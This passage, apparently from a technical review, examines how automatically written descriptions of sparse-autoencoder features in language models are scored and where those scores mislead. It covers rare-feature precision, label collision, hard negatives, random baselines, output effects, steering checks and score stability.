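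NLAs also require a lot of compute. Describing each activation takes about 500 output tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training an NLA for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, not counting the initial training on summaries. Anthropic has released its code, along with trained NLAs for several open-weight models, so outsiders can use the method on those models but not on Claude.

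Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by adding a short final training phase in which they used a language model to reward true statements about the text and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the generated texts became vague and hedged.

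## When does a high score hide a bad description?

A broad description can score well when the test passages that don't activate the feature are chosen at random, as "the word 'stop'" did. That score is more misleading for rarer features.

### Rare features and random passages

Suppose a scorer working from a description accepts 80% of the passages on which the feature is active and 10% of the others. Its balanced accuracy is (0.80 + 0.90)/2 = 0.85, well above the median detection score of 0.74 in Paulo and colleagues' standard set-up.

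In ordinary text, the feature is active in one passage in 1,000. Using the same description on 100,000 passages, the scorer accepts 80 of the 100 active ones and 9,990 of the 99,900 inactive ones. Only 80 of the 10,070 accepted passages, or about 0.8%, activate the feature.

In general, if the feature is active in a share $\pi$ of passages, and the scorer accepts a share $r$ of the active ones and a share $q$ of the inactive ones, then

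$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\,q}$$

Balanced accuracy depends on $r$ and $q$ but not on $\pi$, so it stays the same however rare the feature is.

| Feature is active in | Balanced accuracy | Accepted passages that activate it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 passage in 2 (the usual test) | 0.85 | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.85 | 7.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.08% |

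If a feature is active in one in 1,000 passages, $q$ would have to fall from 10% to about 0.08% for half of the accepted passages to be right. A test with 100 random inactive passages can't measure a rate that low. A description with that $q$ would produce no false acceptances 92% of the time, but so would one with ten times that $q$ 45% of the time. A researcher would need about 3,700 inactive passages to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one false acceptance at the lower rate. At the token counts and prices given earlier, GPT-6 Luna could judge that many for about 7 cents per feature, or roughly $70,000 for a million features. The scorer's own error rate would also have to be well below one in 1,000, which would be hard for a cheap model to achieve.

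It makes sense to choose test passages so that the feature is active in half of them. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that is active only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text would probably contain neither, so it couldn't test the description. But a score from the enriched sample doesn't measure how well the description would do on ordinary text.

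### One description, many features

A description can fit every passage that activates its feature and still fit other features equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this descriptive collision. The evidence comes from 722 SAE features that human experts had labelled for an earlier study of circuits. The features are from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M.

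The experts used only 235 different labels for the 722 features. Most features (82.1%) shared a label with at least one other, and 40.3% shared one with at least nine others. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. According to the experts' notes, some of these are active in algebra, some in scientific writing, and some in several languages, while some predict particular words such as "are". Picking out one feature from 722 takes 9.5 bits of information. The labels supply 6.65 bits on average, which leaves a reader about as uncertain as if they had to guess among seven features.

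A detection score doesn't measure whether a label distinguishes a feature from similar ones. Two features with the same label that are active on the same test passages get the same score, so "plural nouns" could score 0.95 for each of 101 features without helping anyone tell them apart.

The rate of 82.1% is probably higher than a random sample of features would give, because the collection is concentrated in a small area of grammar. The fifteen most common labels all concern grammatical number or gender. Some of the repetition may be harmless. Of the 106 labels that the experts used more than once, 60 covered features in different layers. A network can carry the same information through several layers, and the layer number then distinguishes the features. The data also have a small problem, since the counts for the two models add up to 747 and McCann mentions removing only one duplicate.

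McCann did not measure collision among machine-written labels but expects it to be at least as common, partly because automatic pipelines choose labels by scores that don't reward distinctness. That is plausible, but machine labels are often much longer than the experts' labels, which averaged only three words, so exact repeats should be rarer. Two long labels can still mean the same thing without matching word for word. The collision rates that He et al. report for machine labels account for such matches in meaning, but they count something too different to compare with McCann's figure.

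McCann proposes scoring a label on how well it separates its feature $f$ from similar ones. The researcher finds the $k$ features that are most often active on the same texts as $f$. For each such neighbour $g$, the researcher collects texts $t^+$ on which $f$ is active and $g$ is not, and texts $t^-$ on which $g$ is active and $f$ is not. A judge model sees only the label $E$ and gives each text a probability $J$ that $f$ is active. The score is

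$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\big(J(t^+, E) > J(t^-, E)\big)$$

A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, the judge reads 64 texts, fewer than the 200 passages in Paulo and colleagues' detection test. McCann describes the procedure but has not run it.

Dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label would be simpler, but it would only penalize labels with identical wording. It would cut a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to 0.009, and adding a different irrelevant word to each label would restore the full score.

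### Five coffee features

Machine-written labels for different features can overlap without being identical. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, studied SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B with labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They found more than 150 features with "coffee" in the label, five of them in layer 18. For each of those five, they chose ten terms that fit its label, such as "Coffeehouse playlist" for the label about cafés, and measured all five features on all 50 terms. The table gives the rescaled total activation for each set of terms.

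| Feature's label | Drinks terms | General coffee terms | Experience terms | Café terms | Culture terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Coffee and related terms | 1.89 | 2.02 | 1.45 | 2.50 | 4.16 |
| Coffee and coffee-related experiences | 3.38 | 1.81 | 0.86 | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | 4.18 | 3.35 |
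| Coffee and its cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.09 |

If the labels were specific, each set of terms would activate the feature whose label it was chosen to match more than any other feature. That happened for only two of the five sets, the general coffee terms and the café terms. The drinks terms activated the "experiences" feature seven times as much as the drinks feature.

Ronge and colleagues conclude that the labels can't be used to tell the features apart. The café label did better than this conclusion suggests, since its feature was the most active one on café terms and responded to them more than to any other set. The test was also small. It used terms without context, which put the drinks feature at a disadvantage because that feature responds to words after "cup of" or "drank" and not to "coffee" on its own. Its label is still poor, because "cup of poison" activates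 the feature too.

Other labels in the study are too narrow. A feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences is also active on "exposure" in photography, and one labelled "references to coffee" responds to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". As with the buffer label, a test on only the strongest activations could miss both errors. Another feature, labelled as mentions of climate change, is active on almost 97% of all tokens. Nearly every passage would count as active, so a standard detection test would have trouble finding inactive ones.

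### Passages that almost fit

One way to get hard negatives, the inactive passages that resemble active ones, is to take passages that activate a neighbouring feature. Paulo and colleagues suggest looking for neighbours with similar decoder directions, and cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of descriptions could not separate such features. The coffee features would make good tests for one another. The test can be unfair if the neighbour is a duplicate. Zhang and Wang find SAEs in which distinct features have nearly identical decoder directions, and an accurate label for one may also have to fit the other.

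Another way is to search the corpus for the tokens that usually activate the feature and keep the passages where they don't activate it. For the "stop" feature, the search would find passages containing phrases like "bus stop". This takes little work, because the researcher has already recorded the activations.

A language model can also write near misses by changing one detail of an active passage. The researcher then has to run each one through the subject model, because the feature may still be active on it. Someone testing the drinks feature might well have written "cup of poison" as a counterexample, but the feature would have been active on it, which would show how the label should change.

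Hard negatives lower the scores of broad labels, but how far they lower them depends on how many the researcher includes. The label "the word 'stop'" has a balanced accuracy near 1 when all the inactive passages are random, 0.5 when they all contain "stop", and 0.75 when half of them do. None of these numbers is the label's precision on ordinary text. To estimate that, the researcher can score the two groups separately and weight them by how common they are:

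$$q = h\,q_h + (1-h)\,q_r$$

Here $h$ is the share of inactive passages that belong to the hard group, and $q_h$ and $q_r$ are the rates at which the scorer accepts hard and other inactive passages. In the earlier example, 900 of the 99,900 inactive passages contain "stop", so $h$ is about 0.009. The scorer accepts all of those and no other inactive passages, so $q_h = 1$, $q_r = 0$, and $q$ is also about 0.009. With $\pi = 0.001$ and $r = 1$, the formula gives the true precision, 10%.

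Fifty hard negatives are enough for a fair estimate of $q_h$, whereas random sampling would have needed thousands of passages. But the method works only if $q_r$ is close to zero. A text search can confirm this for a label about one word, but not for a label about a formal tone, because passages that fit could appear anywhere in the corpus.

### Features that miss their own concept

Sometimes the description summarizes the examples fairly, but the feature doesn't respond to other text of the same kind. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using descriptions. They showed GPT-4.1 mini 15 short passages that activate a feature, had it write ten new ones like them, and ran those through the subject model. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new passages that activate it.

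They applied the test to an SAE with a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. The test uses only ten passages per feature, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would activate on five or fewer passages about 15% of the time. It would almost never activate on two or fewer, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23.

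The new passages could have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people compare them with the originals without knowing which kind they were looking at. The raters judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

One known cause of misleadingly high scores is *feature absorption*. If an SAE has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, training for sparsity tends to keep the mathematics feature off when the algebra feature is on. The label "mathematics" would then fit almost everything that activates the first feature, and random test passages would rarely include the algebra that fails to activate it.

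The problem grows with the size of the SAE. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Detection scores, however, can rise with size. In Paulo and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 9B, the median score was 0.70 for an SAE with 16,000 features and 0.74 for one with 131,000. The sensitivity figures may also be too high, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that stopped responding when they shortened the examples. These exclusions removed 79% of their sample from the million-feature SAE.

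A better interpreter might still help when a feature has a low sensitivity score, because GPT-4.1 mini and the raters may both have overlooked a pattern. The existing descriptions were part of the problem, since in early trials, adding an automatic description to the writing prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. After looking at samples, Tian and colleagues concluded that the descriptions were too general.

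### Patterns that come from the dataset

Researchers knew before automatic descriptions existed that a convincing pattern can come from the choice of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took neurons from BERT, an early language model from Google, and collected the sentences that activated each one most strongly in several datasets. A neuron's top sentences in one dataset often seemed to share a simple concept, but its top sentences in another dataset suggested a different one. This happened partly because each dataset covers only a small part of the range of sentences possible in English. They found the same illusion for combinations of neurons, so the polysemanticity of single neurons doesn't fully explain it.

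Testing a label on held-out passages doesn't help if they come from the same dataset as the passages used to write it. The made-up cooling feature's food label, which was based on recipes, would pass every test on more recipes. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore use corpora ranging from text like the SAE's training data to computer code.

### What a random network can score

A baseline shows what score a method gets when there is nothing to find. Paulo and colleagues used two baselines. The random descriptions mentioned earlier scored 0.51, and an SAE with random weights scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. These scores are well below those of trained features, so the tests do separate real labels from arbitrary ones.

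Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used a different baseline in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained the SAEs normally but randomised the subject models, which were Pythia networks with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. The fuzzing scores for trained and random networks overlapped at the largest model size, but the random networks scored lower at the smallest.

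These results are compatible, because a random network still receives real text, and the same token always enters it as the same vector. Suppose an activation is a combination of a few ingredients, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. A random layer that multiplies $x$ by a matrix $W$ produces $Wx = (WD)z$, which contains the same few ingredients pointing in new directions. An SAE can recover some of them, but only after training. Real layers also include nonlinear steps, but in Heap and colleagues' small simulations these seemed to preserve the structure or even sharpen it.

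The ingredients that survive are mostly individual tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $t$. A feature active only on "file" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3. In the trained networks entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, so that "file" never looked the same twice, the scores fell almost to chance.

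The replies mostly accept the result but dispute what it means for SAEs. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter points out that each of the three random-network features in the paper's appendix responds to a single token, which is the easiest kind of feature to describe and score. Another blames the evaluation method and would bet that features from random networks are much worse. The discussion also quotes a 2023 check in which Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. They found many single-token features and could make little sense of the others. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score isn't evidence that SAEs learn something from trained networks, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

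"The word 'file'" is an accurate description of a feature that responds to "file", even in a random network. It therefore gets a high score, but you can't tell from the score whether training produced the feature. Single-token features also distort comparisons between interpreters, because a weak model can label them as well as a strong one can. A sample full of them will make the two look alike. Reporting scores separately for high-entropy features would make the comparison fairer.

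In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they trained the SAE but kept each decoder direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The average score for 200 features of Gemma 2 2B was 0.88 with this version, compared with 0.90 with the ordinary SAE. The test used 50 active passages and 50 random inactive ones, so it could not have penalised broad labels much.

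This baseline is only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can get 36% of its squared length from training, and the encoder, which determines when a feature is active, was free to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The scores thus fall when the encoder is bad but hardly change when the decoder is constrained, as expected, since the test depends only on when a feature is active.

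Some measures work better when people have already marked which concepts appear in the data. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches the features of image SAEs to such concepts. Its matching scores drop sharply for an untrained SAE and for random activations. Another measure in the same comparison gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones.

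Averages can mislead even when the individual scores are sound, because most of them count every feature equally. Zhang and Wang weight features by *dominance*, a feature's share of the total activation on an input:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

In a study of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input, and more than 30% in some SAEs. The most dominant features were harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. An SAE can therefore have a high average score even when its labels are worst for the features a researcher will see most often.

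## Does the description say what the feature does to the output?

A description written from activating examples covers when an SAE feature is active, but not what its decoder direction does to the output. Anyone who strengthens the feature based on its label assumes that the label also describes this effect.

A feature's description often doesn't say what the feature does to the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. The text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its detection score is only 0.6. The feature tends to be active where a word about reputation is likely to come next, so an interpreter would have to do much of the subject model's predicting to see what the examples share. Paulo and colleagues call this an *output feature*, one whose effect on the output is easy to describe. They argue that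 such effects may stay easy to describe even when a more capable subject model's features respond to inputs too complex for an interpreter.

A feature's effect on the output can differ from what activates it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe a layer 8 feature of Gemma 2 that is active on the word "primary". Strengthening it a lot makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", instead of writing about primary things. Another feature, in layer 22, promotes the word "hair", but none of the tokens that activate it are among those it promotes. Strengthening it by the right amount produces a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess.

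Arad and colleagues studied 100 features per layer in two Gemma 2 models and found that features in the first half of the network mostly track the input, while those in the last third mostly affect the output. Few features did both. A label written from examples is therefore least likely to predict how a feature affects the output if the feature is in the late layers, where steering works best.

### Describing the effect

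A researcher can collect evidence about the output in two ways. One uses only the weights. The model's last step turns a vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the researcher can apply that step directly to the decoder direction $d$:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(d)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the token scores, and the largest entries of $w$ correspond to the tokens that $d$ promotes. The other way is to strengthen the feature while the model reads ordinary prompts and record which tokens become more likely. In a worked example from Paulo and colleagues' prompt, strengthening a neuron after "For some reason" raises the probability of "one" by 0.14, and the right description is "numbers".

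Either way, the interpreter receives a list of tokens and describes what they have in common. A closed model can do this because the list is plain text, just as activating examples are.

Collecting this evidence also takes little computation. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) estimate that finding activating examples for the MLP features of Gemma 2 2B takes about 140 times as much computation as the weights method and 390 times as much as the steering method. Both methods also work for features that never fired in the corpus. Using the promoted tokens as clues, Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated 62% of the supposedly dead residual-stream features they tried, but only 9% of those in MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were a single token at the start of a text, so they are weak evidence of when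 the feature would be active in ordinary writing.

A list taken from the weights can mislead because it leaves out what the later layers do. For the "primary" feature, the list contains only forms of "primary", which matches the activating examples but not the feature's effect on the output. Another feature has "contact" at the top of its list, but strengthening the feature makes the model write "lenses".

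Many features have no coherent list of promoted tokens. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, counted a feature as having one if its promoted tokens were similar to each other and clearly stood out from the rest. By their thresholds, about a quarter of Gemma 2's features qualified. They paired features that had a coherent list with comparable features that didn't, and removed each feature on a prompt that strongly activated it. In 88 to 100% of pairs, the score of the feature's top token changed more for the feature with the coherent list. They compared only the size of the change, so this doesn't show that the feature promoted the token. They also found features that influence which earlier tokens the next layer attends to, and a list of words can't describe that.

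### Combining both kinds of evidence

Gur-Arieh and colleagues test whether a description matches both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. In the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passes if the first group has the higher average activation. In the output test, the subject model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", while the researchers change the feature by four different amounts. They do the same with two random features. GPT-4o mini then reads the description and picks which of the three sets of texts it fits, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

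GPT-4o mini also wrote all the descriptions. The table gives the percentage of them that passed each test for two sets of SAE features, one from the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B and one from the residual stream of GPT-2 small.

| Evidence | Llama, input | Llama, output | GPT-2, input | GPT-2, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| Promoted tokens, from weights | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 |
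| Promoted tokens, from steering | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 |
| All three in one prompt | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 |
| Three separate descriptions, joined | 39.1 | 55.5 | 42.4 | 46.9 |

Each figure is uncertain by 2 to 3 points. Token lists are much worse than examples for describing what activates a feature. On the output test, token lists have little or no advantage here. Their advantage was clearer for residual-stream features of Gemma 2 2B, where examples scored 49 and the two kinds of list scored 55 and 57. For Gemma 2, combining the evidence beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests.

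The largest gains in the table are on the input test, which is surprising because the evidence is about outputs. One reason may be that the promoted tokens often match the activating ones, which gives the interpreter more evidence of the same pattern. The baseline was also weak, since it used only the five strongest examples, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not check whether more examples would have helped as much. They suggest a third reason, that a longer description gives the sentence writer more chances to include a word that activates the feature.

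For some features, neither kind of evidence is enough alone. One feature is active on text about business and competition and promotes words about war, which together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared example-based and weight-based descriptions of 100 Gemma 2 features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects that made sense together. For another 23%, the weight-based description was more general, and for the remaining 13%, the two had no clear connection.

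### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues' *intervention score* measures how well a description fits the text that the model writes when a researcher strengthens the feature:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

The scorer reads a passage and estimates the log probability of the description $z$ as a statement of what the passage contains in unusual amounts. The score is the average increase in that log probability when the passage comes from the steered model. If the description is "reputation" and steering adds many words about reputation to the text, the score is high.

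The strength of the intervention has to be the same for every feature in a comparison. Almost any vector makes a model repeat a few tokens if it is added with enough force, and repeated tokens are easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues measured strength by the KL divergence, which is zero if the intervention leaves the model's next-token probabilities unchanged and grows as the new probabilities diverge from the original ones. They adjusted the intervention on each feature until the divergence was within about 10% of a chosen value.

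The two baselines were an SAE with random weights and real features with shuffled descriptions. Features from the trained SAE, paired with their own descriptions, scored well above both. Scores were higher in later layers, which are closer to the output, but random features were hard to describe even there.

In layer 32, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. The two scores were for different descriptions of each feature. The fuzzing score was for a description based on activating examples, and the intervention score was for one based on promoted tokens. The correlation shows that features whose inputs are hard to describe often have effects that are easy to describe, as with the reputation feature. It isn't evidence that labels with high fuzzing scores are bad guides to steering, because the comparison didn't measure how well an example-based label predicts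 the effect of steering.

Puri and colleagues' faithfulness score comes closer to that question, because it can test any existing description. They change the feature by several amounts, and a language model judges what share of the resulting texts express the description. If $R_0$ is the share with the feature switched off and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any setting, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

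A rise from 5% to 24% gives a score of 0.2. The judge rates only whether the concept is present, so a model stuck repeating "hair" could score well.

### How strong does the interpreter have to be?

In Paulo and colleagues' intervention experiments, Llama 3.1 8B was both the interpreter and the scorer. Trained features scored higher than the baselines, which shows that a small open-weight model can summarise lists of promoted tokens well enough to produce informative descriptions. Paulo and colleagues tried only this model, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues used only GPT-4o mini, so neither study shows whether a stronger interpreter would do better.

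The only comparison of interpreter sizes used images. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, gave an image encoder a blank white picture, added a feature's direction to the encoder's activity, and asked the attached language model to describe the image. The descriptions improved as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. But interpreting altered activity is probably harder than finding the theme of a word list.

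Their results also support combining evidence. Given only the images that activated one feature most strongly, the model described the feature as a bird perched on a branch among blossoms. When it saw the same images with the feature strengthened, it wrote "Flowering tree branch". The bird had apparently been in the pictures by coincidence.

### The 2023 test of OpenAI's neuron descriptions

The difference between what a feature responds to and what it causes became a practical problem soon after OpenAI published descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 of the best descriptions, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. Only 64% of the test phrases that fitted a description activated its neuron, and only 50% of the phrases that activated a neuron fitted its description. A neuron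 labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons carried the concepts in their labels. Suppose a researcher gives the model "The year after 2023 is" but sets the "years" neurons to the values they have for "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. They ran such tests on numbers, verbs, times and places. Choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers.

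Single neurons have little influence, but that doesn't fully explain the labels' poor results. When Huang and colleagues chose neurons by measuring which ones were active on the relevant words, instead of by their descriptions, the swaps worked much better. So there were neurons with the right effects that the descriptions failed to identify.

These error rates come from GPT-4's descriptions of an old model, and researchers have since tested newer ones. Choi and colleagues' labels for Llama 3.1 8B passed Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test for 90% of neurons, although about half would pass by chance because a neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero. Tigges and colleagues' simulated activations undid most of the damage from switching neurons off. Predicting the effect of steering remains harder. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' main comparison, the best output scores were between 45%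 and 50% for MLP features and about 66% for the residual stream.

### What to check before steering

A label that correctly describes when a feature is active is enough for someone searching text for passages about hair, but someone who wants to steer the model needs to see what it writes when the feature is stronger or weaker.

Arad and colleagues offer a quick way to rule out features that won't work for steering. They strengthen a feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check whether any of the tokens it promotes becomes likely, which takes one pass through the model. On AxBench, a steering benchmark, keeping only the features that did best on this check raised the average score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare against the original benchmark's lower scores,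 which their own run without filtering already beat. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07, so users may want to check first whether they need steering.

A feature that passes still needs testing at several strengths, on prompts like the ones the user cares about. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered features whose strongest examples were an AI's disclaimers about itself, which produced a contemplative voice in a Qwen model and a collective "we" in a Gemma model. Other features barely respond to steering. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share of features that had not responded by the highest strength tested ranged from 3% in one layer of a 9B model to 46% in another.

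The sign of the effect also needs checking. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared feature-selection scores with the measured effects of steering those features, and the two had opposite signs in 21 to 50% of cases, depending on the model. Steering with a random direction of matched strength is a useful control because it shows how much of the change any disturbance would cause.

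Finally, the user should test the model on tasks unrelated to the label. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering improved a model's safety behaviour but damaged unrelated abilities. Testing features one at a time can miss such damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen could suppress any one of three features without harming unrelated tasks, but when they suppressed all three at the same strength, the model's answers turned into placeholder text.

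## What checks should a description pass before it is trusted?

If a description is good, its score should stay about the same when someone repeats the test on other passages. van der Ben and colleagues checked this with SAE features from two subject models, the small Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment, scored them by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, and changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

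- the corpus (the Pile, other web text, Wikipedia or computer code)
- the sample of passages (five random draws of ten from each feature's 100 strongest)
- the interpreter (Google's Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the description (the original and three paraphrases)

They measured repeatability by the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if each feature's score is the same in every run. It is near 0 if one run's scores don't predict the next run's, and estimates can fall slightly below 0. By convention, 0.75 or more is good and less than 0.5 is poor. Each cell of the table gives the figure for Pythia first, then the one for Apertus.

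| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Sample | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Interpreter | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection scores were fairly stable when the interpreter changed, but fuzzing scores were not. Both interpreters are closed, so the comparison doesn't show whether an open-weight interpreter would change the scores more.

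Drawing a new sample changed the rankings much more. The ten features with the highest simulation scores in one sample and the top ten in another had less than one feature in common on average, about what chance would produce. Someone choosing the "best" ten for closer study would have chosen a mostly different ten from another sample.

The descriptions often hardly changed between samples. For one Pythia feature, all five samples led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variables. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Comparing the wording of two descriptions therefore can't replace repeating the test.

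### Why were the scores so unstable?

Part of the problem was that the test was short. Detection used ten active and ten random passages, so one changed answer moved the score by 0.05, about the same as the standard deviation between features in the sampling experiment. Many features must have had tied scores, which makes a top-ten list arbitrary.

The average simulation score over all the Pythia features ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five samples, even though chance differences between passages should nearly cancel out in an average over more than 200 features. The Apertus averages covered a similar range, with the samples in the same order. The samples must therefore have differed in some way that shifted most features together, perhaps in how the software drew or arranged the passages. That would lower the intraclass correlation even if no feature were hard to describe. It wouldn't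 explain why the rankings changed, so the instability is real, but its size may be specific to this set-up.

A change of corpus is different because it can reveal something true about a feature. The interpreter described another Pythia feature as relating to bacteria and infection when given passages from the Pile, and to computer viruses when given code. Both descriptions scored well on simulation. The feature probably responds to both topics, and neither corpus alone would have shown that. But scores also changed between the Pile and the other collection of web text, and specialised features are a less likely explanation for that change.

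van der Ben and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on fuzzing alone. Their fuzzing averages were only 0.51 to 0.57, barely above chance, and a test that finds almost no signal can't rank features reliably. Paulo and colleagues' version had a median of 0.76 and agreed with human ratings better than any other score they tried. Fuzzing also held up best when the sample changed. The evidence is good reason to distrust a fuzzing score that is close to chance, but it doesn't show that fuzzing is a bad method.

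The corpus and the sample together accounted for 37 to 88% of the variation that came from the pipeline and the SAE design, depending on the score and the subject model. The interpreter accounted for 5 to 11%. If two papers use different passages, a difference they report between interpreters can therefore come mostly from the passages.

### A stability check and what to report

van der Ben and colleagues propose repeating the whole evaluation several times with one thing changed, normally the sample. A score passes if its intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the overlap between the top features is at least twice what chance would give. The second threshold is low. With 250 features and a top ten, an average of less than one shared feature would pass.

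They also ask researchers to report five things:

- the corpus, with its size and subject matter
- how many activating examples the interpreter saw, and how the researchers chose them
- the number of independent samples
- the interpreter's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

The list should also include the scorer, which the study kept fixed, and the choice of inactive passages, because both can change a score a lot.

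### How much can 200 passages show?

Even a perfectly stable pipeline has sampling error. If a scorer is right on a share $p$ of $n$ passages, the 95% margin is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 0.75 on 200 passages has a 95% margin of error of about 0.06. A gap of 0.01 between two descriptions of the same feature is a difference of only two passages, which is not good evidence that one is better. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would take about 7,200 passages.

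Testing both descriptions on the same passages gives a more precise estimate of the gap between their scores, because only the passages where their results differ affect the gap. If the results differ on 20 of 200 passages, the margin of error for the gap is about 0.04. It would be about 0.08 if each description were tested on a separate set of 200 passages.

Choosing the best of many descriptions makes the error worse. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on the error that hold for all the candidates at once. For accuracy with $m$ candidates, the limit at 95% confidence is

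$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/0.05)}{2n}}$$

With 200 passages, the margin of error on a score is 0.10 when one description is tested and 0.13 when 25 are. These margins are wider than the usual one because they hold whatever the true score is. Testing the best-scoring description on fresh passages brings $m$, the number of descriptions tested, back to 1.

For precision and recall, $n$ is the number of passages used to compute that particular measure. If only ten of 10,000 test passages fit a rare description, the researcher computes the description's precision from those ten. Yan and colleagues studied vision models, but the formulas don't depend on the kind of input.

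### Which measure should the researcher compute?

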